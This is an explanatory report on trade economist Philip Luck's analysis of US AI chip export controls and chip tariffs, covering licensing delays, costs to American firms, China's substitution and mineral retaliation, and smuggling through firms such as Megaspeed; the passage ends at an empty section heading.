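# Philip Luck on the Costs and Effectiveness of AI Chip Export Controls

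## Who is Philip Luck, and what do US chip export controls restrict?

Philip A. Luck is a trade economist who directs the Economics Program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute in Washington. One of his main subjects there is export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods, software or technology abroad or require the seller to get a government license first. The best-known US controls of recent years limit China's access to AI chips, the data-center processors that train and run AI models, and to the machines and software used to make these chips.

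Luck accepts controls that protect national security, and favors narrow ones that Washington agrees on with like-minded countries. But in CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* (2026), he and three CSIS colleagues, Kate Koren, Scott Kennedy and Ilaria Mazzocco, argue that Washington now restricts too much, too often acts alone, and has begun to bargain over controls in trade talks. They write that, as a result, American firms lose customers, China works harder on substitutes, and allies start to doubt that proposed controls are about security.

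### From trade economics to the State Department

Luck earned a doctorate in economics at the University of California, Davis, where, according to Luck's website, the trade economist Robert Feenstra chaired the dissertation. Luck taught at Drexel University and Claremont McKenna College before becoming an assistant professor at the University of Colorado Denver. CSIS says Luck studies how trade and migration change firms, supply chains and the demand for skills.

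Luck brought to policy questions such as how readily buyers switch between goods from different countries when relative prices change. Feenstra, Luck and colleagues (2018) estimated this in *In Search of the Armington Elasticity*, separately for the choice between American goods and imports and for the choice among foreign suppliers. The two estimates did not differ significantly for between two-thirds and three-quarters of the goods in the sample. For the rest, buyers switched more easily among foreign suppliers than between foreign and home ones. The paper is not about export controls, but how easily buyers can switch matters a good deal to the effects of such controls. If a Chinese customer can easily replace an American supplier with a Korean or a Chinese one, the American firm loses the sale and China loses very little.

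Luck was deputy chief economist at the State Department from 2022 to 2025, and acting chief economist for some months starting in late 2023. Luck led analysis of how firms evade sanctions and export controls, along with work on supply chains, economic coercion and migration policy. During those years, the Commerce Department wrote the Biden administration's main chip controls. Luck therefore criticizes the policy as a former official of the administration that created it.

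### How a control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Commerce Department to control exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and keeps the list of controlled items. A US company with a foreign order checks its product against that list and considers the destination, customer and likely use to determine whether it needs a license. If it does, it applies to BIS, which normally consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy before approving the sale, refusing it or attaching conditions. For some destinations, BIS announces a "presumption of denial" in advance, but it can still approve individual cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In a March 2026 CSIS survey, more than half the technology companies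 reported reviews that averaged over 180 days.

BIS also restricts exports by customer through its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that nobody may send controlled US goods to without a license. A listing makes trade harder but doesn't necessarily end it. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to two listed Chinese companies, the telecoms and phone maker Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, between November 2020 and April 2021. BIS has also tended not to list businesses that listed companies spin off. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American technology firms.

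Controls that stopped at the US border would miss most advanced chips, because factories in Asia make them. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. Since 2020, for example, US jurisdiction has covered a chip that Huawei designs and a factory in Taiwan makes with American tools, even though no American product changes hands. BIS later claimed similar authority over the Dutch firm ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

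### From one company to a whole industry

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and extended the foreign direct product rule a year later, with both steps aimed at that one company. In October 2022, BIS restricted China as a whole from getting advanced chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, describes how Washington first blocked the chips, then the software and machinery China could use to design and make its own, and then the components it could use to build that machinery.

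The 2022 rule restricted chips based on their total processing power (a threshold of 4,800 on the scale BIS uses) and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips (600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, promptly designed the A800 for China, which was legal to sell there because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the speed test, lowered the processing power threshold to 1,600 and added a measure of performance density, which is processing power divided by the area of the chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, also for China, which fell below the new limits.

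In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. Harithas and Schumacher thought this memory might be a better target than the processors, because three companies held the whole market in 2023 and Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered even the older generation that the ban covered. The same package of controls extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment.

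These controls still allowed a lot of trade. As of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the open channels included older types of chip technology, materials, open-source technology, some advanced chips under license, and computing power that Chinese firms rent from data centers owned by others.

The US has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited AI chip exports to most countries, and in May the Trump administration rescinded it. BIS imposed a license requirement on the H20 that spring and approved sales in August on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. In September BIS extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, but after talks with Beijing that autumn it suspended the extension for a year. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues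 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers outside China that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a license for advanced chips since 19 November 2026.

Luck and colleagues illustrate the widening with a count of Chinese companies that BIS added to the Entity List:

| Period | Chinese companies added |
|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | about 10 a year |
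| 2019–2022 | about 50 a year |
| 2023 | 154 |
| 2024 | 264 |

The 2024 figure is more than five times the yearly average for 2019–2022, and that December's rule package, which added some 140 names, accounts for a large part of it. The jump is only partly about chips, because Washington added many of these companies for helping Russia get around export controls, as the CSIS authors point out. The count also gives a small trading company the same weight as Huawei, and it doesn't measure how much trade the listings stopped. It does support the CSIS authors' view that Washington had moved from singling out particular firms to distrusting large parts of Chinese industry.

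### Costs, benefits and Schelling's criterion

As the number of controls grows, Luck and colleagues want Washington to return to controls that serve national security, "informed by rigorous economic analysis of the costs and benefits". For a chip control, that means estimating what the Chinese military loses, what sales and market position American firms lose, and how both would have fared if Washington had done nothing.

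Congress has already asked for something close to this. The policy statement in the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* permits controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as national security or foreign policy requires. It also calls for continuous evaluation of their effect on American technological leadership, on the reasoning that leadership depends on firms that can compete in world markets. The statement does not specify a method, and some legislators evidently think this work has not been done. In April 2026 Representatives Greg Stanton and Darrell Issa introduced *H.R. 8287*, which would order the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on the impact and effectiveness of the chip controls on China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously, according to Stanton's office.

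The idea predates the statute. In 1958 the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling, who later won a Nobel Prize, defined the purpose of export controls as "to reduce the military strength of another country sufficiently to warrant any costs" to the country that imposes them. He counted any loss of that country's military strength among the costs. The foreign service officer Darrow Godeski Merton quoted the passage in a 2025 article in the *Foreign Service Journal*.

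Schelling's criterion can justify strict controls. A control that cost Nvidia many billions of dollars would meet it if the control held back the Chinese military enough. Low cost alone is not sufficient, since a control that cost almost nothing would still fail if Chinese buyers went elsewhere. Someone who believes that advanced AI will decide the military balance can accept the criterion and still want the strictest controls available. Much of the disagreement with Luck is therefore about how much the controls cost and how much they hold back the Chinese military.

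Neither is easy to measure. In *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, Merton looked for proof that controls had held back the Soviet Union and found little. A 1986 CIA report put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind the American one, but rated export controls only "possibly" a cause and laid more blame on Soviet management. The Soviet system was also bad at using the technology it did obtain. Years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, a survey found that 85 percent of design offices still copied drawings by hand. When a country falls behind partly for its own reasons, it is very hard to isolate how much the controls contributed. Their effect is also hard to isolate in China, a far more capable competitor, because it may advance even while controls slow it down.

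Costs at home are also hard to measure, as Merton's main example shows. After Congress tightened controls on satellite technology in 1999, European competitors gained, and the US share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. Merton attributes the fall to the controls, but the comparison starts four years before the law, so some of the decline may have other causes. Merton credits the later recovery, to about 50 percent, to changes in commercial space policy, which suggests that market share depends on many factors.

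The government's own evaluators lack good data too. In *Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act*, a set of slides from the BIS office that assesses controls, Coyne proposes tracking Chinese production and research spending, along with American and allied market share. Customs statistics, however, sort goods by codes that do not match the control list. BIS restricted certain cooling systems for quantum computers in 2024, but the closest code covers parts of refrigerators and freezers. US exports to China under that code fell 31.8 percent after the restriction, and Coyne rightly calls the evidence inconclusive. Under another code, which includes AI servers, Chinese imports from Malaysia rose from $33.6 million in November 2023 to $405 million in December 2024. Smugglers may have sent controlled chips by that route, but manufacturers were also adding capacity in Malaysia at the time, and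 the code covers many ordinary computers.

Even with perfect figures, it would be hard to compare the costs to each country. Schelling (1967), in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, discussed a remark by the economist Frederic Scherer, who could not see the logic of a nation weighing its own costs against its enemy's. Lost chip sales are measured in dollars, but a delay to a Chinese weapons program is not, so somebody has to decide what a year of delay is worth.

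### Trade as a source of security

In *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, published by CSIS in May 2026, Luck and Christopher Meissner, an economist at UC Davis, argue that trade makes countries safer, so cutting it harms their security as well as their commerce. Luck would count that harm to security when weighing export controls, though most accounts omit it. The paper's evidence comes from a study that Meissner wrote with three other economists, without Luck.

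It is hard to show that trade prevents war, because friendly countries trade more to begin with and wars interrupt trade. In *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the spread of air freight to separate trade's effect from these other factors, with data on pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014. Cheaper flights helped most where the air route was much shorter than the sea route. Goods from Lithuania to Iraq travel about 14,000 kilometers by sea but under 3,000 by air, whereas Germany and Norway already had a short sea route and gained little. Pairs whose trade grew because of aviation also fought less. A doubling of trade between two countries lowered the probability of armed conflict by roughly 30 percent, so a 1 percent risk would fall to about 0.7 percent. The researchers found a similar result when they studied the opening of Soviet airspace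 in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

Cheaper flights also carry tourists, students and soldiers, so the estimate is valid only if those flows don't explain the effect that the study attributes to trade. Feng and colleagues report that the estimate holds up under a wide range of such checks. A larger question is how far the finding applies to chip controls, because the study covers total trade between countries and AI chips are a small part of what the United States and China sell each other. Luck and Meissner apply the finding to broad decoupling, an across-the-board reduction in economic ties with China. They also grant that dependence on a rival can be dangerous, citing Europe's reliance on Russian gas before 2022, and they find the logic of narrow, targeted restrictions defensible. Their evidence suggests that refusing to sell China one class of processor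 would add little to the risk of war unless it led to wider cuts in trade.

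## What do export controls and chip tariffs cost American companies?

American companies lose the sales that BIS's export controls forbid, and while they wait for a license, they can also lose sales that BIS would have allowed. Luck has gathered evidence mainly on licensing delays. The best estimates of losses from forbidden sales come from other economists in the United States and Europe.

### The 2026 licensing survey

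Between January and March 2026, Luck and Kate Koren, deputy director of his program at CSIS, surveyed American technology exporters about their dealings with BIS. Three trade associations sent the questionnaire to their members: the Semiconductor Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council and SEMI, which represents makers of chipmaking equipment and materials. Luck and Koren asked for one response per company, from its head of trade compliance or someone in a similar role. Ten of the 41 respondents stopped after the screening questions, so the results in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* come from 31 companies.

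The rules give BIS 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the president. Most of the companies reported longer waits:

| Answer | Share | Approximate number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews average over 180 days | 56% | 15 of 27 |
| Reviews average 300 days or more | 33% | 9 of 27 |
| Reviews average within the 90-day limit | 22% | 6 of 27 |
| Delays cost the company business or contracts | 54% | 14 of 26 |
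| Delays damaged relationships with customers | 62% | 16 of 26 |
| Over $10 million of exports delayed | 76% | 13 of 17 |

The counts are approximate because not every company answered every question, and Luck and Koren mostly give percentages. If just two of the 15 companies with reviews over 180 days had given a lower figure, the headline finding would have changed from "more than half" to "just under half".

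The 20 companies that named China as a primary market reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the other seven. Several respondents said that BIS seemed to hold applications for China at the final stage until its leaders settled their policy. But companies weren't asked how long applications for each destination took, so the gap may reflect what the two groups sell as well as where they sell it. Seven companies are also too few for a reliable median.

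Some respondents had given up on opportunities because they couldn't predict when a license would come, and 20 percent said they were restructuring their business to avoid items in certain control categories. Several had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS just to find out where an application stood. Most said that foreign competitors made comparable products. Forty-three percent said those competitors didn't face comparable controls, while 39 percent said they did.

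### How reliable are the answers?

Luck and Koren acknowledge the survey's main weaknesses. Companies with bad experiences had more reason to respond, and the associations that distributed the questionnaire have a direct interest in licensing policy. About two-thirds of the companies were in the semiconductor industry and 94 percent had more than 500 employees, so the results may not hold for small exporters, which could well fare worse. Nobody could check the answers, including one company's report of $6.5 billion in delayed exports, which Luck and Koren treat as an outlier that may represent its total sales of a product line.

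The figure for delayed exports also depends on which companies it includes. The 76 percent is a share of the companies that disclosed an amount, and about a third declined to. In a later CSIS commentary, Luck, Koren and two colleagues wrote that 42 percent of companies had over $10 million in exports delayed. The two figures probably describe the same 13 companies, since 13 is 76 percent of 17 and 42 percent of 31. The 42 percent is the safer minimum because it treats companies that kept their figures private as if they had no more than $10 million delayed.

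Luck and Koren compare the waits with an official average of 38 days in 2023. That average covers all licenses, including those for firearms and oilfield equipment, whereas the survey is mostly about chips and chipmaking tools, so the comparison exaggerates the slowdown. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports averages of 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025 in its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. By this measure, most of the slowdown happened before the Trump administration took office. However, the official average includes only applications that BIS has finished processing, so an application that has been pending for a year does not raise the average until BIS decides it.

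The Semiconductor Industry Association found that its members' licenses for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a republished Bloomberg article. This average falls between the other two figures and suggests that the longest waits in the CSIS survey were for China, or that reviews slowed later.

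Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports similar complaints from a July survey by the US-China Business Council. Two-thirds of the companies surveyed had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. The survey had only 31 respondents and its sponsor represents companies trading with China, so it has much the same weaknesses as Luck and Koren's. Together, the surveys make it hard to doubt that some large exporters wait far beyond the legal limit, but they can't show how common such waits are.

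Sources agree less about the cause. TTNews reports that nearly a fifth of the staff in the BIS licensing unit had left and that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, insisted on reviewing and being able to veto nearly every license. In CSIS's *Management Matters*, William Reinsch, a former head of BIS, blames this central control for the backlog. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that the tighter control had not caused a backlog, and attributed the drop in processed licenses partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications.

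### Slow licensing and strict licensing

If BIS answered every application within a month, American companies would avoid most of the cost of delay, but they would still lose every sale that BIS refused. The CSIS survey doesn't measure those lost sales, so its results support running the licensing system better but don't show that the controls are too strict.

Delays and refusals overlap, because a Chinese customer who has waited a year has in effect been refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that it granted only 16 new licenses for sales to Entity List companies in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. The Bureau describes this as the end of "rubber-stamping". Some of the delays that companies describe may therefore result from deliberate policy, which extra licensing officers would not change.

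Most of Luck and Koren's recommendations concern administration. They want an oversight body to check whether BIS meets its deadlines, using a live dashboard or a quarterly report that would not expose the contents of applications. They also want more licensing officers who understand semiconductors, and they would let career staff decide routine cases. Applicants would get automatic updates and an explanation when a policy decision is holding up their case. They would also revive the Technical Advisory Committees, through which industry experts advise BIS on its rules.

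Other evidence supports the proposals on staff and industry contact. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS had not assessed how many people and what skills it would need in the long term, even as its workload grew. Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap* that in November 2026 the Commerce Department was stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

People who want stricter controls can also support faster licensing. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized BIS both for drastically slowing license approvals and for adding no companies to the Entity List since October 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

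### What the forbidden sales cost

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 New York Fed staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues examined what happens to American suppliers when BIS puts their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They identified the suppliers from a database of business relationships and compared them with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry.

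After a listing, the suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost about $130 billion. Their revenue, profits and employment also declined relative to similar companies, and banks tightened their lending to them. Capital spending did not fall significantly. Crosignani and colleagues infer that the listings forced short-term adjustments, such as job cuts, without greatly changing the companies' long-term investment opportunities.

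Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared these customers would resell the goods to listed companies. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

The $130 billion is a drop in the companies' market value, not a yearly loss of sales. It also doesn't measure the effect of the October 2022 chip controls. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, by Kirti Gupta, Chris Borges and Andrea Leonard Palazzi, links the 2.5 percent fall to those controls, but Crosignani and colleagues measured investors' reactions to the listing of particular customers. The figure is good evidence that blacklisting Chinese customers hurts their American suppliers, but weaker evidence about a ban on selling one class of chip to a whole country.

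Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, address that question more directly in *Throwing sand in the chips*. They studied four rounds of US controls, from June 2020 to November 2023, that applied to buyers throughout China, and left out the Entity List. They compared exports of the controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports to China of chip-industry products that the US had not controlled. These comparisons help separate the effect of the controls from changes in the world chip market and in trade with China.

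They found that the controls cut US chip exports to China by 21 to 36 percent, depending on the method. They calculate that an export tax of roughly 4 to 7 percent would have had a comparable effect. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China did not change significantly, but other countries' rose by 66 percent on average, with increases of 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan. American toolmakers roughly maintained their sales to China but missed the growth that their foreign competitors had.

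The controls may not have caused all of that boom. China was already spending heavily on its chip industry, and Bonnet and colleagues' estimate of the increase fell to about 37 percent when they allowed for broader shifts in demand. Chinese companies also hurried to buy Dutch and Japanese machines before those governments imposed their own controls, so some of the foreign gains may have come from early purchases that would not recur.

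Customs data can also miss American losses. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and a chip that goes from Taiwan to a Chinese buyer does not count as a US export. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by about 26 percent after the controls. Some of that drop was probably lost business for American companies that design chips in the United States and have them made in Taiwan.

### Could lost sales reduce research?

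Chip companies spend heavily before they sell anything, and they need large sales to recover the money. Suppose a company spends $1 billion designing a chip. If it sells a million of them, the design adds $1,000 to the cost of each. If it loses its Chinese customers and sells only 800,000, the design adds $1,250. The company must then raise its price or accept a lower profit, and either way it may have less to spend on the next design.

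Gupta and colleagues fear that lost sales could leave American companies with less money for research, which would weaken their products and reduce sales further. They call this worst case a "death spiral". In 2022 China accounted for 31.4 percent of the world's semiconductor purchases, and American companies made 53.4 percent of the sales there. The controls cover only part of that trade.

Evidence that research has suffered is limited. Crosignani and colleagues found that capital spending stayed stable, which counts against the death spiral, though a company can keep building factories while cutting research spending. Bonnet and colleagues cite another study in which American suppliers of targeted products became less innovative. Neither finding isolates the effect of the AI chip controls. Nvidia has recently had more orders than it can fill.

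### When every AI chip has another buyer

The best argument that the chip controls now cost Nvidia very little rests on this shortage. In *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), James Sanders, Janet Egan and Rory Madigan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue that a chip sold to China is one that an American or allied company cannot buy. In late 2025, TSMC's chief executive put demand for its advanced production capacity at about three times what the company could supply. High-bandwidth memory was also scarce, and new factories for chips or memory take years to build.

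Nvidia's older chips, such as the H200, use the same scarce manufacturing capacity as its newest ones. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty was holding up H200 sales to China, Nvidia switched some of its TSMC capacity to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. Nvidia lost Chinese orders but used the capacity to fill American ones, so its total sales may not have fallen.

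The argument is persuasive for AI chips during a shortage, so past estimates may overstate what the controls cost now. The suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied struggled to find new customers, but most of the listings they studied came before the surge in demand for AI chips. Luck's case is therefore weaker if it relies on Nvidia's immediate loss of revenue.

But this argument applies only while a product is scarce. A company that sells chip-design software can serve American and Chinese customers at the same time, so losing the Chinese ones doesn't free up supply for anyone else. In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive expected supply to meet demand in 2027, although the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030. By the time shortages end, Chinese buyers may have turned to domestic suppliers.

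### Tariffs on chips for data centers

Luck also opposes broad chip tariffs, which raise what American companies pay for imported chips. The tariffs tax parts needed for AI data centers, which the U.S. government wants built quickly.

In August 2025, after President Trump proposed a 100 percent tariff on semiconductors, Luck estimated in CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* that current and proposed tariffs would add $75–100 billion to the cost of AI infrastructure over five years. That amount would pay for 15 to 20 very large data centers. The estimate was preliminary, and Luck said a full accounting would take time. A 100 percent tariff could raise the price of an AI server by as much as 75 percent. Companies such as Google and Amazon might absorb that increase, but small AI developers could not. Luck added that a tariff only on chips imported on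 their own would encourage companies to import finished electronics containing the chips instead.

Luck, Evan Brown, Michael Gary and Koren published a more detailed analysis, *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, through CSIS. They calculated that about 54 cents of every dollar spent on data centers goes to semiconductors, with about 45 cents for chips in servers and 9 cents for chips in storage equipment. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that opposes such tariffs, supported the work financially.

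If 54 cents of every dollar spent on a data center goes to chips, a $1 billion data center contains about $540 million worth of them. Luck and colleagues assume that 60 percent of these, or $324 million worth, are imported. A 25 percent tariff on those imports would add $81 million, or about 8 percent, to the cost of the data center. If all the chips were imported, the increase would be 13.5 percent. The higher figure may be more accurate for AI data centers because, as Luck noted in 2025, American factories did not make the graphics processors that account for much of their cost. Both figures apply only if the builder pays the whole tariff and buys as many chips as before.

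By the same method, a 100 percent tariff would raise the cost by about 32 percent, or roughly $870 billion on the $2.7 trillion that Luck and colleagues expect the country to invest by 2030. Their own estimate is $1.44 trillion, which is possible only if the tariff applies to every chip, including the 40 percent that they assume are made in the United States. They do not expect a tariff that broad, and they estimate that one that exempts companies that invest in American manufacturing would add very little to the cost.

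The tariffs now in force are much narrower. Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that a presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026 imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted those for American data centers. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, the United States imported $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, largely free of this tariff. Data-center builders do face higher metal prices. Luck and colleagues list 50 percent tariffs on steel, aluminum and copper, with exclusions for processor boards and server racks.

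Luck's warning about chips thus mostly concerns tariffs that Washington might still adopt. A government review that could end the data-center exemption was due by 1 July, but the administration had not published it by late August. In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the administration was preparing a "targeted" chip tariff and that companies producing in the United States would not pay it, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), published in October, estimates that extending chip and server tariffs to data centers would cost about $180 billion a year. Over five years that would be roughly ten times Luck's 2025 estimate, so the result depends heavily on which tariffs are included and how much companies are expected to build.

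## Have the controls slowed China's AI, and how has China responded?

The controls have left Chinese AI companies with far less computing power than their American rivals, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. China has responded by replacing American technology and building its own export control system. Luck writes mainly about these two responses. The CSIS papers Luck co-wrote on export controls contain no estimate of how much the controls have delayed China's AI.

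### Replacing American technology

For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips usually worked better. In CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that the controls gave those companies their own motive to switch. A company that fears losing its American supplier has reason to try a Chinese one, even if the product is worse. The Chinese supplier then earns money for research and learns from its customers what to fix. Luck, Koren, Kennedy and Mazzocco similarly argue in their CSIS article on the export control arms race that the controls helped bring into line Chinese companies and officials who had been less committed to giving up American technology.

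In *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, William Reinsch, Luck's predecessor in the Scholl Chair at CSIS, distinguishes two ways a company can stop relying on American technology. It designs out the technology when it finds another source for it, and designs around it when it develops something new that makes the American product unnecessary. Huawei, for example, began exploring ways to stack chips in 2022. Several less advanced chips working together in one package can match a more advanced chip, so a company that masters stacking has less need for the factories that the controls prevent it from using. Reinsch wrote two years after the October 2022 controls and thought they had accelerated an existing Chinese policy.

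Luck and colleagues' best example of design-out is the software used to design and check a chip's circuits before the chip is made. During a trade dispute in 2025, the Commerce Department restricted sales of this software to China through "is informed" letters, which notify particular companies that they need a license, rather than through a general rule. Washington withdrew the restriction a few weeks later. By then, according to the CSIS article, Beijing had shifted funding to Chinese software companies, and it remained just as determined to replace the American products afterward.

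The example is persuasive because the ban was so short. It can't have deprived Chinese chip designers of much, so their government was probably reacting to the risk of another ban. But Luck and colleagues don't say how much the funding was or which companies received it, which makes it impossible to tell how much was new.

If the example is right, Washington also has less to gain from relaxing its older controls. Chinese buyers who kept looking for substitutes after a ban of a few weeks are unlikely to stop because Washington lifts one that has lasted years. The software case is therefore a better argument against imposing new controls casually than for removing existing ones.

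### Retaliation with minerals

China has also adopted its own export controls. In *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* (April 2025), Luck and Richard Gray argue that these developed largely in direct response to American measures. Using a timeline from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, they identify four cases between August 2020 and February 2025. The main American triggers were additions to the Entity List, use of the foreign direct product rule and bans on chip sales to Chinese buyers. China retaliated by restricting exports of minerals and metals, often within days.

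In December 2024, China banned exports of antimony, gallium and germanium to the United States, one day after BIS issued its package on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools. In February 2025, as a new American tariff took effect, China announced that it would require licenses to export tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium to any country.

A response that comes within a day is unlikely to be a coincidence. But China must have prepared these measures earlier, because no government can design a licensing system in a day. The American action may therefore explain their timing better than it explains why China wanted them. Four cases in which China retaliated also don't show how often it didn't. The biggest American step, the chip controls of October 2022, fits the pattern less well, because China did not start licensing gallium and germanium exports until 2023. And some of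 the later Chinese measures were responses to tariffs, as Luck and Gray acknowledge, so Washington might have provoked them even without chip controls.

China's older policy of self-reliance gives it good reason to replace American chips whatever Washington does. That policy is a much weaker explanation for China's own export controls, since selling gallium brings in income. Luck and Gray's evidence doesn't prove that American controls caused the Chinese ones, but retaliation is the most natural explanation for many of them.

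Retaliation can also hurt the industry the chip controls are supposed to protect. Chipmakers need antimony, gallium, germanium and indium, and data centers need transformers, which China makes in large numbers. Luck and Gray worry that further American controls, particularly on older types of chips, could lead China to use its own controls proactively, and they think Washington would have few ways to respond.

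They recommend that the Commerce Department lead a study of where American industries depend on Chinese production, especially for minerals and medical supplies, and share the results with allies. They also want the State Department to set up regular talks with China on export controls, and officials to track changes in Chinese law that could allow new forms of retaliation. These steps would help Washington estimate the harm a control would cause before imposing it, but not determine whether the control was worth that harm.

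Later events seem to support the warning. In January 2026, when the United States had effectively paused new controls on China, China restricted exports to Japan. Chinese exports of the affected products to Japan fell by 43 percent over the next two months, according to the later CSIS article. In CSIS's *Press Briefing* (2026), held that May, Luck said that China's use of its rare earths had "clearly" chastened the Trump administration to some degree, and that the United States would need a long time to reduce its dependence on them.

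### How much computing power does China have?

Chinese companies now make AI chips in significant numbers. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell report in the CSIS article on localization that Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, and that at least nine Chinese chipmakers have passed 10,000 shipments or orders. The Zhenwu is supposedly comparable to Nvidia's weakened H20. The H200, which Washington has since agreed to license, is far more powerful than the H20, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). McGuire, who supports strict controls, argues that a country needs both good AI chips and very large numbers of them.

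Chinese factories have struggled to produce chips in large numbers, partly because so many of the chips are defective. Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences* cites analysts' estimates that fewer than 50 percent were usable, compared with 90 percent or more at leading companies elsewhere. A factory where 45 percent of chips are usable has to make twice as many as one where 90 percent are to deliver the same number, so each usable chip costs about twice as much to produce.

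Some Chinese executives have said publicly that they are short of chips. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice president at Tencent's cloud business, called the limited supply of processors and computing power "the most severe problem". Wang expected tighter American controls to widen China's lag in AI adoption in the short term. Gregory Allen, director of the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, quoted these remarks in CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. The remarks deserve some weight because Beijing's campaign for self-reliance gives executives a reason to keep quiet about shortages, although those who want American chips also have a motive to complain.

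Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, published on 2 December 2026, gives the latest estimate of the overall gap. It projects that without much stricter enforcement, the United States will have six or seven times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms can use. The Chinese figure is especially uncertain because some of the computing power reaches China illegally or comes from data centers abroad.

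Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, shows how large this trade may be. McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and no experience running data centers. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars and bought AI chips worth billions. Its suppliers needed no license because, on paper, Megaspeed was Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers.

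At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, senators repeatedly asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips Megaspeed had received, but got no clear answer. Huang denied having known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire thinks the number of chips is the most important thing to find out, because without it nobody can say how much damage the diversion did.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centers abroad, largely without restriction, until BIS's November 2026 rule. The same rule requires licenses for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also restores restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from getting TSMC and Samsung to make AI chips for them. A week later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List.

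The controls have achieved less than intended because of the leaks. But the leaks are also evidence that Chinese companies could not get enough suitable chips at home, because otherwise they would have had little reason to rent them in Malaysia or buy them through intermediaries. Defenders of strict controls therefore have a strong case that the controls have held China back on computing power, though nobody has measured by how much.

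### Why Chinese models lag by less

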